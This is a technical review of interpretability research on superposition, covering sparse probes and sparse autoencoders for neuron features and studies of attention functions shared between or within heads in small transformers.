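Elhage and colleagues were very unsure what would carry over from toy networks to real ones. In May 2023, Anthropic still described its experiments on real models as inconclusive. That month, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reported what its researchers believed was the first example of superposition over the neurons of a real language model.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" used sparse probes to study language models. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations, such as whether a text is in French. An ordinary linear probe may use every neuron in a layer, while a k-sparse probe may use at most k. If a probe with k = 1 works well, one neuron is enough to detect the property. If it fails but a probe with k = 5 works, the information may be spread over several neurons. The study covered over 100 properties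 in ten categories and seven of EleutherAI's Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Compound words seemed a likely place to find superposition, because a model needs to recognise a very large number of phrases like "social security", whose meaning differs from the meanings of its two tokens. The researchers chose 21 such phrases and trained probes to separate each one from other pairs that shared one of its words. For every phrase, they found many single neurons that did this almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model was active for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to a fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe", so anyone who looked only at those 20 examples would have wrongly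 concluded that the neuron responded just to that fragment.

Several neurons together can identify a phrase reliably even if each one alone is unreliable. Suppose that three neurons each have an activation of 1 for "social security" and for a thousand other phrases, and that no other phrase activates more than one of them. Their sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else. Coarse coding locates a dot in the same way, by the overlap of several large fields. In the trained model, some other inputs activated a single neuron more strongly than "social security" did, but the sum of three neurons separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed. Phrases suit this scheme unusually well because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so two such phrases never interfere with each other by occurring at once.

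The result clearly shows several polysemantic neurons jointly identifying one thing. Superposition also requires more features than neurons, which the researchers argued was plausible because GPT-3, an earlier model from OpenAI, probably stores information about more people than it has neurons (roughly five million). To test whether they had merely found a rotated code, they compared the 50 best single neurons with the 50 best coordinates after a random linear mixing of the activations. The neurons predicted the phrases better, so the neuron axes do matter. Neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers also tended to combine large input weights with large negative biases, as expected if the biases serve to discard weak interference.

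A probe may need several neurons for reasons other than superposition. The property might be a union of narrower ones, as when a model detects athletes with a separate neuron for each sport. It might also be a composition, as when a model detects living female footballers with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for football. Unions are easy to recognise because only one of the neurons is active for each athlete, but composition is harder to distinguish from superposition.

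### Features with a neuron of their own

The same study found neurons that looked dedicated to a single context, mostly in middle layers. One was active on French text and another on US patent documents. A third responded to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Such contexts affect the prediction of nearly every token, which may make them important enough for the model to represent without interference. Evidence for a context also accumulates, so a neuron's activation tends to vary by degree, and weak but genuine activity is hard to distinguish from interference.

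Setting the French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model to zero raised prediction error on French text by 8% on average and barely affected other text. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons instead of 12,000, removing one neuron raised error on French text by only 0.2%. A natural explanation is that other neurons in the larger model also carry the information, though later layers could also have compensated for the loss. Sparse probes are poorly suited to settling this, because a probe built on the smallest sufficient set of neurons leaves out redundant ones. A successful one-neuron probe therefore shows that one neuron is enough to detect a property, but not how many others carry it.

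It is also hard to prove that a neuron has only one function. The French neuron responded to French names in English text, which is perhaps unsurprising, but a neuron might also respond to something rare and unrelated that a random sample of text would miss.

Larger models used fewer neurons per property on average, with many exceptions. Some properties, including many facts about people, had a dedicated neuron only in larger models. The number of neurons used for compound words and parts of speech changed little. For other properties, the number may even increase with model size. A large model can have separate neurons for the different reasons a word is in capitals (an abbreviation, a constant in a program, shouting), so a probe for capitals in general needs several of them.

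### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A probe can find only properties that somebody has thought of testing. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder to search for features without naming them beforehand. They studied a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. The autoencoder approximates each vector x of 512 activations as

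x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where each direction dᵢ has length one and each strength fᵢ is zero or positive. It calculates a strength by multiplying x, less the constant vector b, by a set of weights, adding a bias and applying a ReLU. Training adjusts all the weights and directions to minimise

(squared error of the approximation) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

for a fixed number λ. The second term keeps most strengths at zero. Without it, the method would have no way to choose among the many possible sums when there are more directions than neurons. In the triangle example, the vector (1, 0) is equal to w₁ but also to 2w₁ + w₂ + w₃, because the three directions add up to zero. The strengths total 1 in the first sum and 4 in the second, so the penalty favours the first.

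More powerful methods exist for finding sparse sums, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover features that the transformer itself could not use. They chose sparse autoencoders, which have nearly the same structure as an MLP block and should be about as powerful. They trained autoencoders of various sizes on eight billion activation vectors and examined one with 4,096 features most closely. Of these features, 168 never became active in a test on 100 million examples.

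One of the 4,096 features responds to Hebrew text. Its activation correlates at 0.55 with a simple test for Hebrew characters. Some of the mismatch is probably because the model splits most Hebrew characters into two tokens, and another feature responds to the first token. When the Hebrew feature is active, it makes further Hebrew characters more likely.

No single neuron behaves like the Hebrew feature. The closest neuron has a correlation of only 0.1 with it, and the researchers found no Hebrew among the examples that activate each neuron most strongly. Any information the neurons carry about Hebrew must therefore be in their weaker responses, which someone inspecting neurons one at a time would normally not look at. A second transformer was trained from different random starting weights, and its autoencoder also had a Hebrew feature. The two features had a correlation of 0.92, so the feature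 is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

Bricken and colleagues describe a similar feature for Arabic script, whose direction has 27 neurons with coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude. The three largest coefficients are negative, so the feature is represented partly by certain neurons being less active than usual. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The same neuron is closest to both the Arabic and Hebrew features, and it responds to a mixture of languages other than English. Languages are good candidates for sharing neurons because a text is rarely in two languages at once. Removing the Arabic feature from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, which shows that the model uses this direction.

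The researchers chose these examples because a computer can easily recognise the scripts. To see whether typical features were as clear, one of them rated samples without knowing whether they came from features or neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where a score above 8 meant quite interpretable. When the autoencoder's approximation replaced the real activations, the model kept 79% of the benefit it gets from its MLP block, so the approximation missed a fair amount of what the block does.

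The researchers chose the number of directions, 4,096, so it is not a count of the model's features. An autoencoder with 512 directions found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while one with 4,096 found three and one with 16,384 found many more. The Hebrew result is therefore strong evidence that a feature can be spread over many neurons, but weaker evidence about how many features share them.

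### What counts as recovering a feature

Much of the later theory concerns how a network or a researcher recovers features that share neurons. In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues count features as in superposition only if a decoder can recover them, so whether features qualify depends on which decoders are allowed.

Two features can be stored in one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability p. A ReLU decoder reads f₁ as the positive part of h and f₂ as the negative part, and it fails only when both are active. It recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 99% when p is 0.01. The best linear decoder recovers 50%, however rare the features are. Its estimate of f₁ has to rise when h goes from 0 to 1, so it must fall by the same amount when h goes from 0 to −1, even though f₁ stays at 0 when only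 f₂ turns on. A linear probe can do badly on a feature that a network reads almost perfectly, so a poor probe score does not show that the feature is absent.

Another decoder can also recover more from the triangle code. When the first two features are active, the ReLU reads each at half strength. A decoder that searches for the non-negative strengths with the smallest total that reproduce h finds the correct values, 1, 1 and 0, so h still contains the information that the ReLU readout loses. No decoder can recover the strengths when all three features are equally active, because h is then zero.

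For larger codes, the gap between decoders grows with k, the number of features active at once. Shi and colleagues report that the dimensions needed for a single linear map to work for every combination of features grow almost as k². For a decoder that searches for the sparsest solution, they grow roughly in proportion to k, provided the directions are suitable. Such a search takes a lot of computation, and a transformer layer cannot directly carry it out, so the second figure is more a limit on what the code contains than on what a network can use.

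### Storing features and computing them

The toy network stores features already in its input. The "social security" neurons do something harder, combining "social" at one token with "security" at the next to produce a new feature. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* calls the first case representational superposition and the second computational superposition, which it notes was less well understood.

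Shi and colleagues describe a construction that shows how shared neurons could compute such combinations. Each neuron receives a random subset of on-off features, adds them up, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it becomes active when at least two of its inputs are. To check whether two particular features are both present, one averages the many neurons that receive both. Because each neuron receives many pairs, other pairs will sometimes activate some of those neurons, but the average stays close to the correct answer if few features are active at once.

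A network needs more dimensions to compute features than to store them. If only a few features are active at a time, m dimensions can store a number of features that grows exponentially with m. Adler and Shavit (2024) considered networks of fixed depth and numerical precision whose parameters can be set to compute any ordered list of d′ combinations of features. The width m of these networks must grow at least as fast as the square root of d′, so the number of combinations can grow only about as fast as m². This bound applies to an architecture that can handle every list, and a network built for one particular list may need less width.

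Researchers have disagreed about whether training finds such solutions. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Its error was lower than that of a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the others, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to an accidental mixing of the features in the task, and it disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then changed how training penalised errors. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors on single features much more heavily, the features shared neurons, with each feature using five to seven of the 50 neurons and each neuron serving ten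 to twelve features. Training can therefore produce shared computation, but on this task the result depended on how errors were penalised.

The survey also points out that every pair of features is readable in suitable random networks without any training. This somewhat weakens the evidence from the compound-word probes, since a probe can detect a phrase from information the model does not use. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* tested its context features by removing neurons, but its evidence for the compound-word case came from activations and weights. Bricken and colleagues tested how their features affect the output, so the evidence for the Arabic feature is stronger in this respect.

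### How much superposition explains

Superposition was meant to explain polysemantic neurons, but other causes can produce them too. Bricken and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose a network has one on-off neuron and must predict the next token from four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and each call for a different token. If the neuron is active only for A, the network predicts perfectly when A occurs and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is active for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron has the lower loss, even though a single active neuron leaves no room for overlapping directions. The researchers had trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, hoping to get readable neurons, but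 the neurons remained polysemantic.

Rotated codes and accidents of random initialisation are further causes, and Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. A neuron's strongest examples can also suggest a single clear meaning where there is none, much as the "Schönhe" examples did for the neuron that also responds to "prime factors". Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the inputs that most strongly activated a random direction formed a coherent pattern about as often as those that most strongly activated a real neuron.

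## Jermyn et al. 2023: attention functions shared between heads in a toy model

Attention heads could share functions much as neurons share features. A layer has far fewer heads than neurons, so it might run out of heads first. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan looked for such sharing in *Attention Head Superposition*, a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. According to the introduction, readers should treat the updates like preliminary results that a colleague describes at a lab meeting. Within two months, Jermyn and Olah had come to doubt that "superposition" was the right word for what they had found.

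### Skip-trigrams that compete for a head

The note studies one simple kind of attention function, the skip-trigram. The skip-trigram [C]…[A] → [X] is the rule that X becomes more likely to come next if the current token is A and C occurred somewhere earlier, as in "keep … in → mind". Jermyn, Olah and Henighan expected more general attention functions to exist, but thought skip-trigrams were enough to demonstrate the effect.

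One head can implement many skip-trigrams if each has a different earlier token. It has difficulty with pairs like "keep … in → mind" and "keep … at → bay", where different current tokens attend back to the same earlier token but need different outputs. Jermyn et al. call these skip-trigrams OV-incoherent. The errors "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" showed that what a head copies does not depend on which token is attending. Weaker attention from "at" would shrink the head's whole contribution but leave "mind" ahead of "bay".

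To see how trained models handle this, Jermyn et al. trained small one-layer transformers on random token sequences in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. The embeddings were trivial, so the attention heads had to implement the skip-trigrams. When there were more incompatible skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread them across heads. In the note's illustrated example, every skip-trigram involved at least two heads, although some could each have had a dedicated head.

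The researchers introduced the term "attentional feature" for a relationship between two tokens that corresponds to a linear combination of heads, by analogy with a feature that corresponds to a combination of neurons. They drew diagrams of which tokens attended to which and how each head changed the output, but the diagrams soon became too complex to read as the number of skip-trigrams increased.

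### Three functions in two heads

In a small example of how the sharing can work, A, B and D all attend back to C, and the next token should then be X for A, Y for B and Z for D. When head 1 attends to C, it adds (2, −2, 1) to the logits of X, Y and Z, which are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Head 2 adds (−2, 2, 1). Since a head's attention weights sum to one, a head that doesn't attend to C has to attend somewhere else. In this example, it attends to a token from which it copies nothing, as both heads do when C is absent.

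| Current token | Head 1 adds | Head 2 adds | Total for X, Y, Z | Top prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (2, −2, 1) | nothing | (2, −2, 1) | X |
| B | nothing | (−2, 2, 1) | (−2, 2, 1) | Y |
| D | (2, −2, 1) | (−2, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 2) | Z |

At D, the two heads cancel each other out on X and Y and reinforce each other on Z. If X, Y and Z are the only candidates, X has a probability of 72% after A, and Z has a probability of 79% after D. Tripling all the weights raises these probabilities to 95% and more than 99%.

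Examining each head separately gives the wrong answer for D. Head 1 attends from D to C and favours X, so it appears to implement [C]…[D] → [X], while head 2 appears to implement [C]…[D] → [Y]. The model instead predicts Z. Ablating head 2 at D cuts the probability of Z from 79% to 27% and makes X the top prediction, while ablating head 2 at A has no effect. Each head has two functions, and both share the function for D. Mathwin and colleagues, in *Gated Attention Blocks*, use the same arrangement of three skip-trigrams in two heads to explain attention head superposition.

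Two heads can hold more than three such functions. Each possible next token has a pair of numbers, which are the amounts that heads 1 and 2 add to its logit when they attend fully to C. In the example, these are (2, −2) for X, (−2, 2) for Y and (1, 1) for Z. If the heads attend to C with weights a₁ and a₂, the logit of X is 2a₁ − 2a₂, which is the dot product of its pair with (a₁, a₂). One can therefore place the pairs for n next tokens at equal angles along a quarter circle of radius R and let each current token's attention weights point in the direction of the right one. The right token then has a logit of R, and its nearest competitor has

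R · cos(90° / (n − 1))

The gap between functions is 0.29R with three functions but only 0.015R with ten, so with ten the weights must be about 19 times as large to give equally confident predictions. Each position has only one current token, so the functions never have to operate at the same position. Interference between them is therefore always of the alternating kind, which is easier to deal with than interference between two features that are present at once.

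### A solution that needs only two heads

After the May note, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah studied a simpler model and found that two heads can implement a large number of OV-incoherent skip-trigrams with zero loss (Anthropic, *Circuits Updates — July 2023*). The May note had therefore been wrong to assume that a model with more incompatible skip-trigrams than heads was short of heads.

One head, which can be called the copying head, always attends from the current token to itself. It raises the logit of whatever token should follow if C occurred earlier. The other head cancels this contribution unless C is present. It attends to C whenever it can and copies nothing from there. If there is no C, it attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what the copying head adds. For the skip-trigram [C]…[A] → [X], with a strength of 5, this gives:

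| Is C present? | Copying head adds | Cancelling head adds | Total for X, Y, Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | (5, 0, 0) | nothing | (5, 0, 0) |
| no | (5, 0, 0) | (−5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The same two heads can also handle B and D, and a hundred more tokens, if their OV circuits have enough dimensions. The OV circuits no longer need to depend on which token is attending to C, because the copying head takes its input directly from the current token. In a transformer with trained embeddings, the copying head might be unnecessary. The skip connection also carries the current token to the output regardless of what came before it, so it could supply the (5, 0, 0), leaving only a single cancelling head needed.

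Conerly and colleagues report that each head in the trained models took over some of the skip-trigrams, rather than one head copying and the other cancelling. But since two heads are enough in principle, a model with two heads and many skip-trigrams is not necessarily compressing anything. The researchers were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description, at least if superposition means representing features as directions in activation space.

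### Are skip-trigrams the wrong units?

A network's solution may look distributed only because the observer has divided the task into units that the network does not use. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, gives an example with neurons. A network with four ReLU neurons learned to approximate the product of two numbers, x and y. A convenient method uses the identity

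xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

because a few ReLU neurons can approximate each square with straight lines. Anyone who tests whether a neuron responds to x or to y will find that it responds to both, and may call it polysemantic. There are only two quantities, though, and the computation looks simple in terms of x + y and x − y. No superposition is involved.

Chan also points out that softmax lets one token inhibit the contribution of another, so a one-layer transformer is not simply a sum of skip-trigrams. If C appears in the context, it can draw a head's attention away from the current token and remove whatever the head was copying from there. A list of skip-trigrams cannot express this, because each entry adds a fixed amount regardless of the other tokens. The cancelling head relies entirely on this inhibition.

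The objection refutes the counting argument in the example with A, B and D, which has three skip-trigrams but only two heads. The alternative solution produces the same top predictions with one function per head, "add what follows the current token" and "cancel it unless C is present". More skip-trigrams add entries to the OV circuits but no new function. Having more skip-trigrams than heads is therefore not evidence of superposition.

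It does not follow that the solution with (2, −2, 1) and (−2, 2, 1) is the copying-and-cancelling solution in disguise. There, both heads copy something from C, whereas in the other solution neither does. One can still look for tidier units by taking half the sum and half the difference of the two heads' outputs:

(0, 0, 1) and (2, −2, 0)

These two units are at right angles. The first favours Z, and the second favours X over Y. Head 1 is their sum, and head 2 is the first minus the second, so the heads look like the rotated code in which two neurons each responded to both dice and poetry. But switching to the new units doesn't remove the interference. X and Y still share one axis with opposite signs, and the output for A includes an unwanted 1 for Z, which gives Z a probability of 27%. That error is a better sign of crowding than the number of skip-trigrams, because it remains whichever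 units are used.

The May note's practical advice to be cautious about studying a single head in isolation also holds despite the objection, because it applies equally to the copying-and-cancelling solution. On its own, the copying head would make X likely after every A, and the cancelling head would make X unlikely after an A without an earlier C. Neither head contains the rule that X follows A only if C came first, so two heads can share a skip-trigram even when each has one clear function.

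### A toy model with known attention functions

Jermyn, Olah and Conerly avoided the dispute about units by deciding in advance what the functions were. In another Anthropic update, from January 2024, they generated data with five attention heads, each representing one true attentional feature, and trained a model to reproduce the result with two heads.

Each of the five had a fixed random OV circuit, W₁ to W₅. For every sample, the researchers generated random residual-stream vectors, X, and a random attention pattern for each head, A₁ to A₅. The target was the combined output of the five heads followed by a ReLU:

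ReLU(A₁XW₁ + A₂XW₂ + … + A₅XW₅)

The smaller model received the five attention patterns and learned a matrix that mixed them into two. It used the same matrix to mix the five OV circuits into two. Feature k therefore has a pair of numbers, m_k, which give its share in each head. Multiplying out the two heads shows that the model computes

ReLU(Σ (m_k · m_l) A_k X W_l)

where the sum runs over all pairs of features k and l, including each feature paired with itself. The terms with k = l are the ones that the target contains. The others are interference, in which information moves along one feature's attention pattern but passes through another feature's OV circuit. Their size depends on the dot product of the two features' pairs, just as interference in *Toy Models of Superposition* depends on the dot product of two feature directions. The five pairs lie in a plane and cannot all be at right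 angles, so the model cannot represent all five features without interference.

When the OV circuits were sparse, the researchers' plots of the five learned pairs strongly resembled the geometry in *Toy Models of Superposition*. This geometry tended to disappear when the circuits were dense. The reason is presumably the same as for features. With sparse circuits, most interference falls on outputs whose correct value is zero, where the ReLU can remove it if it is negative. With dense circuits, the interference changes outputs that the model needs.

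This experiment gives cleaner evidence than the skip-trigram experiment because the functions do outnumber the heads, but its model is less like a transformer. The model receives the attention patterns as input instead of computing them, so it cannot learn something like the cancelling head. Its mixing matrix can also have negative entries, whereas softmax weights are always positive. The experiment therefore shows that attention functions can share heads in superposition, but not how often they do so in ordinary models. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, cites such a toy model as part of the reason for looking for attention superposition in trained language models, and reports significant evidence of it there.

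### When the answer depends on two earlier tokens

Heads may also have to cooperate when the current token is always the same. In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Greenspan and Wynroe (2023) trained a one-layer attention-only transformer to recognise pairs of numbers. Each relevant sequence ends in 0 and contains exactly two numbers from 1 to 4, possibly the same one twice. The other tokens are noise. Each of the ten possible pairs has an arbitrary answer that the model must learn. For example, the answer for 1 and 4 is 3, and for 3 and 3 it is 7.

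The researchers call this task OV-coherent because the attending token is always 0. But what a head should copy from a 3 still depends on whether the other number is 1, 2, 3 or 4. A model with two heads solved the task with perfect accuracy.

Each head learned a ranking of the numbers and attended only to the highest-ranked one present. Head 0's ranking was 2, 3, 4, 1, and head 1's was the reverse. So if the context contains two different numbers, the heads always attend to different ones. When head 0 attends to 3, the context cannot contain a 2, because it ranks 2 higher. Head 0 can therefore raise the answers for every pair containing a 3 except 2–3.

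| Numbers present | Pairs favoured by head 0 | Pairs favoured by head 1 | Pair favoured by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and 4 | 3–3, 3–4, 1–3 | 4–4, 3–4, 2–4 | 3–4 |
| 3 and 3 | 3–3, 3–4, 1–3 | 3–3, 2–3 | 3–3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2–2, 2–3, 2–4, 1–2 | 1–1, 1–4, 1–3, 1–2 | 1–2 |

The table idealises the pattern, since the trained heads did not raise all of these answers equally. The exclusions are useful because, if both heads attended to 3 and favoured every pair with a 3, they could not identify 3–3. The two orders are reversed, so head 1 rules out every other number that head 0 still allows.

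Whether ten pairs in two heads count as superposition again depends on the units used for counting. Greenspan and Wynroe found that one head can solve the task if it has at least four dimensions, enough to store each of the four numbers separately. Suppose the head divides its attention equally between the two numbers present, and a number with full attention adds 4 to the score of every mixed pair that contains it and 5 to the score of its own repeated pair. For 3 and 4, each number gets half the attention, so the correct answer scores 2 + 2 = 4 and no other scores more than 2.5. For 3 and 3, the correct answer scores 5 and the others at most 4.

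This head needs information about four numbers, not ten separate functions. The model with reversed preferences had two heads of five dimensions each, so either head alone would have had enough room. Training still produced a shared solution, so sharing between heads does not show that there are too few of them. Similarly, weight decay in Hinton's family-tree network sometimes split a function between two neurons when one would have been enough.

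A version of the task with smaller heads is closer to the crowding of features in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The model still reached perfect accuracy on the relevant sequences when each head had only one dimension, which surprised the researchers. Such a head can write only multiples of a single vector, so the combined output of two heads lies in a plane, where the model has to distinguish ten answers. With fewer than three dimensions per head, the heads sometimes split their attention between numbers, and the researchers found these solutions much harder to interpret. They did not vary how often the relevant numbers occurred, so it remains unclear whether sparsity matters here as it does for features.

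### Gated attention blocks as a remedy

If the heads in an attention block share functions, one might try to replace the block with a larger one whose heads do not. Mathwin and colleagues trained such a replacement to reproduce the original block's output from the same input. It had twice as many heads, and each head had a gate for every pair of positions. The gate multiplies the head's attention weight for that pair by a value between 0 (fully closed) and 1 (fully open), which depends on the vectors at the two positions.

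Training also penalised the replacement for having several heads' gates open on the same pair of positions. The penalty grows with the sum of the gate values, each raised to the power of 0.6. One fully open gate contributes 1 to this sum, while two half-open gates contribute

2 × 0.5^0.6 ≈ 1.32

so it is cheaper to use one head than to divide the work equally between two. Weight decay, by contrast, favours splitting. The researchers also held the size of the value and output weights fixed. Otherwise the model could have reduced the penalty by making the gates tiny and the weights correspondingly large.

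Jermyn et al. tested the method on a one-layer model with four heads, trained on five OV-incoherent skip-trigrams. They counted a skip-trigram as belonging to one head only if the model still gave the right answer after they removed any combination of the other heads. Four of the five passed in the original model, and the fifth, [0]…[4] → [9], depended on all four heads. All five passed in the gated block, which had eight heads. The method also worked on two other trained models, and on models whose weights they had set by hand to share functions in the way they had described. The trained models did not follow that scheme exactly. For example, different heads did not always attend fully to the shared earlier token, and the researchers did not investigate what those heads did instead.

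It is unclear how much of this success is due to the gates. Eight heads are more than enough to give each of five skip-trigrams its own head, and Mathwin and colleagues did not extensively compare their block with an ordinary eight-head block or with one whose gates carry no penalty. They adjusted the penalty by hand for each model. If it was too weak, the sharing remained, and if it was too strong, the block learned none of the skip-trigrams. The penalty also applies only to heads that attend between the same two positions. Greenspan and Wynroe's heads usually attend to different numbers, so the penalty may not separate them.

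The wrong-units objection also applies to the remedy. Suppose the original block used a copying head and a cancelling head. A gated block with the same solution would need two open gates from each current token to itself, one for each head. Using a separate head for each skip-trigram would need only one open gate, from the current token to C, so the penalty would be smaller. Training could therefore produce one skip-trigram per head even if the original block never represented skip-trigrams separately. Mathwin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study in depth whether the two blocks work the same way internally.

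## Janiak et al. 2023 and after: one attention head with several functions

In the toy example with A, B and D, two heads shared three functions and each head had two of them. A head can also have several functions without sharing any, and this is easier to look for because it requires studying only one head. A well-documented case is head 1.4 (layer 1, head 4, counting from zero) of a small language model that Neel Nanda trained on ordinary text and Python code. The model has four layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks.

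### Two functions in one circuit

*A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* reports head 1.4 in a study of how the model completes a Python function's docstring, the text that explains the function. The function's first line lists its arguments, for example "load, size, files, last". In one common style, the docstring has a line for each argument, in the same order, beginning with ":param". After ":param load", ":param size" and a third ":param", the next token should be "files". The model gets about 75% of such cases right.

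To find out how, the researchers replaced the model's activations, a few at a time, with activations from a prompt with different argument names. They also added extra arguments to the first line, so that counting lines would give the wrong answer. They found a route with four steps:

1. In the function's first line, head 1.4 attends from the comma after "size" back to "size" and copies it to the comma.
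2. Head 2.0 attends from "files" to that comma, so the position of "files" now carries the information that "size" came before it.
3. At the last "param", head 1.4 attends to the token that followed the previous "param", which is again "size", and copies it there.
4. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use both pieces of information about "size" to attend from the last "param" to "files", which they copy to the output.

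In the first step, head 1.4 acts as a fuzzy previous-token head that spreads its attention over the last few tokens. In the third step, it acts as an induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

To check whether the head was doing the same thing in both places, the researchers tested it on short artificial sequences consisting of a start token, a token S, three different words, and S again. From the second S, a pure induction head would attend to the first of the three words, and a pure previous-token head would attend to the third. When S was "param", head 1.4 followed the induction pattern. When S was a comma, it attended mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. With most other words, such as "lemon", it attended only to the start token, which the researchers take to mean that it was inactive.

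The head's function seems to depend on the wider context as well as the current token, and earlier heads probably supply that context. If an equals sign came just before the second comma, the head switched to the induction pattern there too. The researchers think this helps with default values, as in "size=None, files=…", where the argument's name is no longer just before the comma.

### Head 1.4 on ordinary text

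Janiak, Mathwin and Heimersheim (2023) then studied the head on 5,000 prompts sampled from the model's training data. These gave about 5 million rows of attention weights, each showing how the head divides its attention from one position. They defined a few simple behaviours and assigned a row to one behaviour, or to a mixture, if that behaviour or mixture accounted for at least 95% of the row's attention.

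The most common behaviour was attending to a few previous tokens. Inactivity was also common, and so were rows that fitted none of the definitions. For two kinds of line break followed by spaces, about 87% of the rows remained unclassified. Many of these rows still followed a pattern. For instance, from a line break with seven spaces, the head often attended to an earlier line break with a larger indentation, which the researchers called "bigger indentation". They think this explains most of the unclassified rows for that token. The unclassified share therefore depends partly on which behaviours the researchers had defined, and their list of the head's functions is incomplete.

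A head may attend to a token without copying anything useful from it, so attention patterns alone do not show that a behaviour matters. Janiak and colleagues therefore wrote prompts for three behaviours and ablated the head at one position at a time. They did this by making the head attend only to the start token, as it does when inactive, because setting its output to zero could take the model outside its normal operation.

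| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top predictions | Mean probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| bigger indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| previous token | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

The mean probability of the correct token falls by 0.47 in the previous-token case, the largest drop of the three, although the effect looks much weaker than the others when measured by top predictions. The correct token starts with such a large lead that it usually remains the top prediction even after losing more than half its probability.

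Janiak and colleagues repeated the ablation at all the other positions in the prompts. This lowered the probability of the correct token by less than five percentage points in the induction prompts and had a negligible effect in the other two sets. The large drops therefore come from what the head does at the position in question, not from something it does earlier in the prompt.

This is good evidence that one head has at least three functions that affect the model's predictions. But it comes from prompts written to bring out those functions, so it doesn't show how much the model relies on them in ordinary text. Janiak and colleagues made no real progress in explaining how the head implements the three behaviours. They believe that training favours several uses for one head because this saves parameters, but they did not test this.

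The researchers ablated only head 1.4, so the experiments also don't establish whether other heads share these functions. The large drops show that no other head fully makes up for its loss. But the model still gets 80% of the previous-token prompts right, so other heads may well contribute there. The docstring study had noticed one candidate, head 1.0, which behaved like a fuzzy previous-token head but mattered only after the researchers had disabled most of the other heads.

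### How common are heads with several functions?

*Successor Heads* (2023) reports a similar case in a larger language model, which suggests that head 1.4 may not be just an oddity of a small attention-only model. The paper studies a head that raises the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "second" after "first". On ordinary text, the head also raises the probability of acronyms of earlier words and copies of earlier tokens. These functions can compete at a single position. For example, after "the First Limited Corporation," the head could reasonably raise the probability of either "Second" or "FLC".

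Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to estimate how common this is. They surveyed all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model with twelve layers of twelve heads. In each layer, they joined the outputs of the twelve heads into one long vector and trained a sparse autoencoder on it. A feature direction d then consists of twelve slices, one per head. The share of the feature that belongs to head k is

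h_k = ‖d_k‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖ + … + ‖d₁₂‖)

where ‖d_k‖ is the length of the slice for head k. If a feature has slices of length 0.8 and 0.6 for two heads and zero for the rest, the two heads' shares are 57% and 43%.

For each head, one researcher examined the ten features with the largest shares and judged whether they had something in common:

| Top ten features | Heads | Share of heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
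| all related | 14 | 9.7% |
| all related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.5% |
| two clear groups | 4 | 2.7% |
| anything else | 118 | 81.9% |

Kissane and colleagues conclude that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic, counting every head outside the first row as polysemantic. If we instead count the eight heads with one or two exceptions as having a single function, the figure falls to 85%.

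Kissane and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because a head whose top ten features are related might still have a second function, with features that rank eleventh or lower. But the method can also label a head polysemantic when it arguably has only one function. The top ten features of head 5.10 all concern the context of a text and make words that belong to that context more likely. The annotator labelled the head polysemantic because some of the contexts were unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues accept that it could equally be called a general context head with one function.

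The autoencoders are another source of error, because some of their features may not reflect anything the model uses. In layer 8, the researchers could interpret only 60% of a random sample of 30 features. At that rate, ten randomly drawn features would all be interpretable less than 1% of the time (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006), so a head could fail the test because of a poor autoencoder. A head's top ten features are not a random draw, though, and the problem is much smaller in layer 0, where 97% of the sampled features were interpretable. "At least 90%" is best read as a rough estimate based on one person's judgement.

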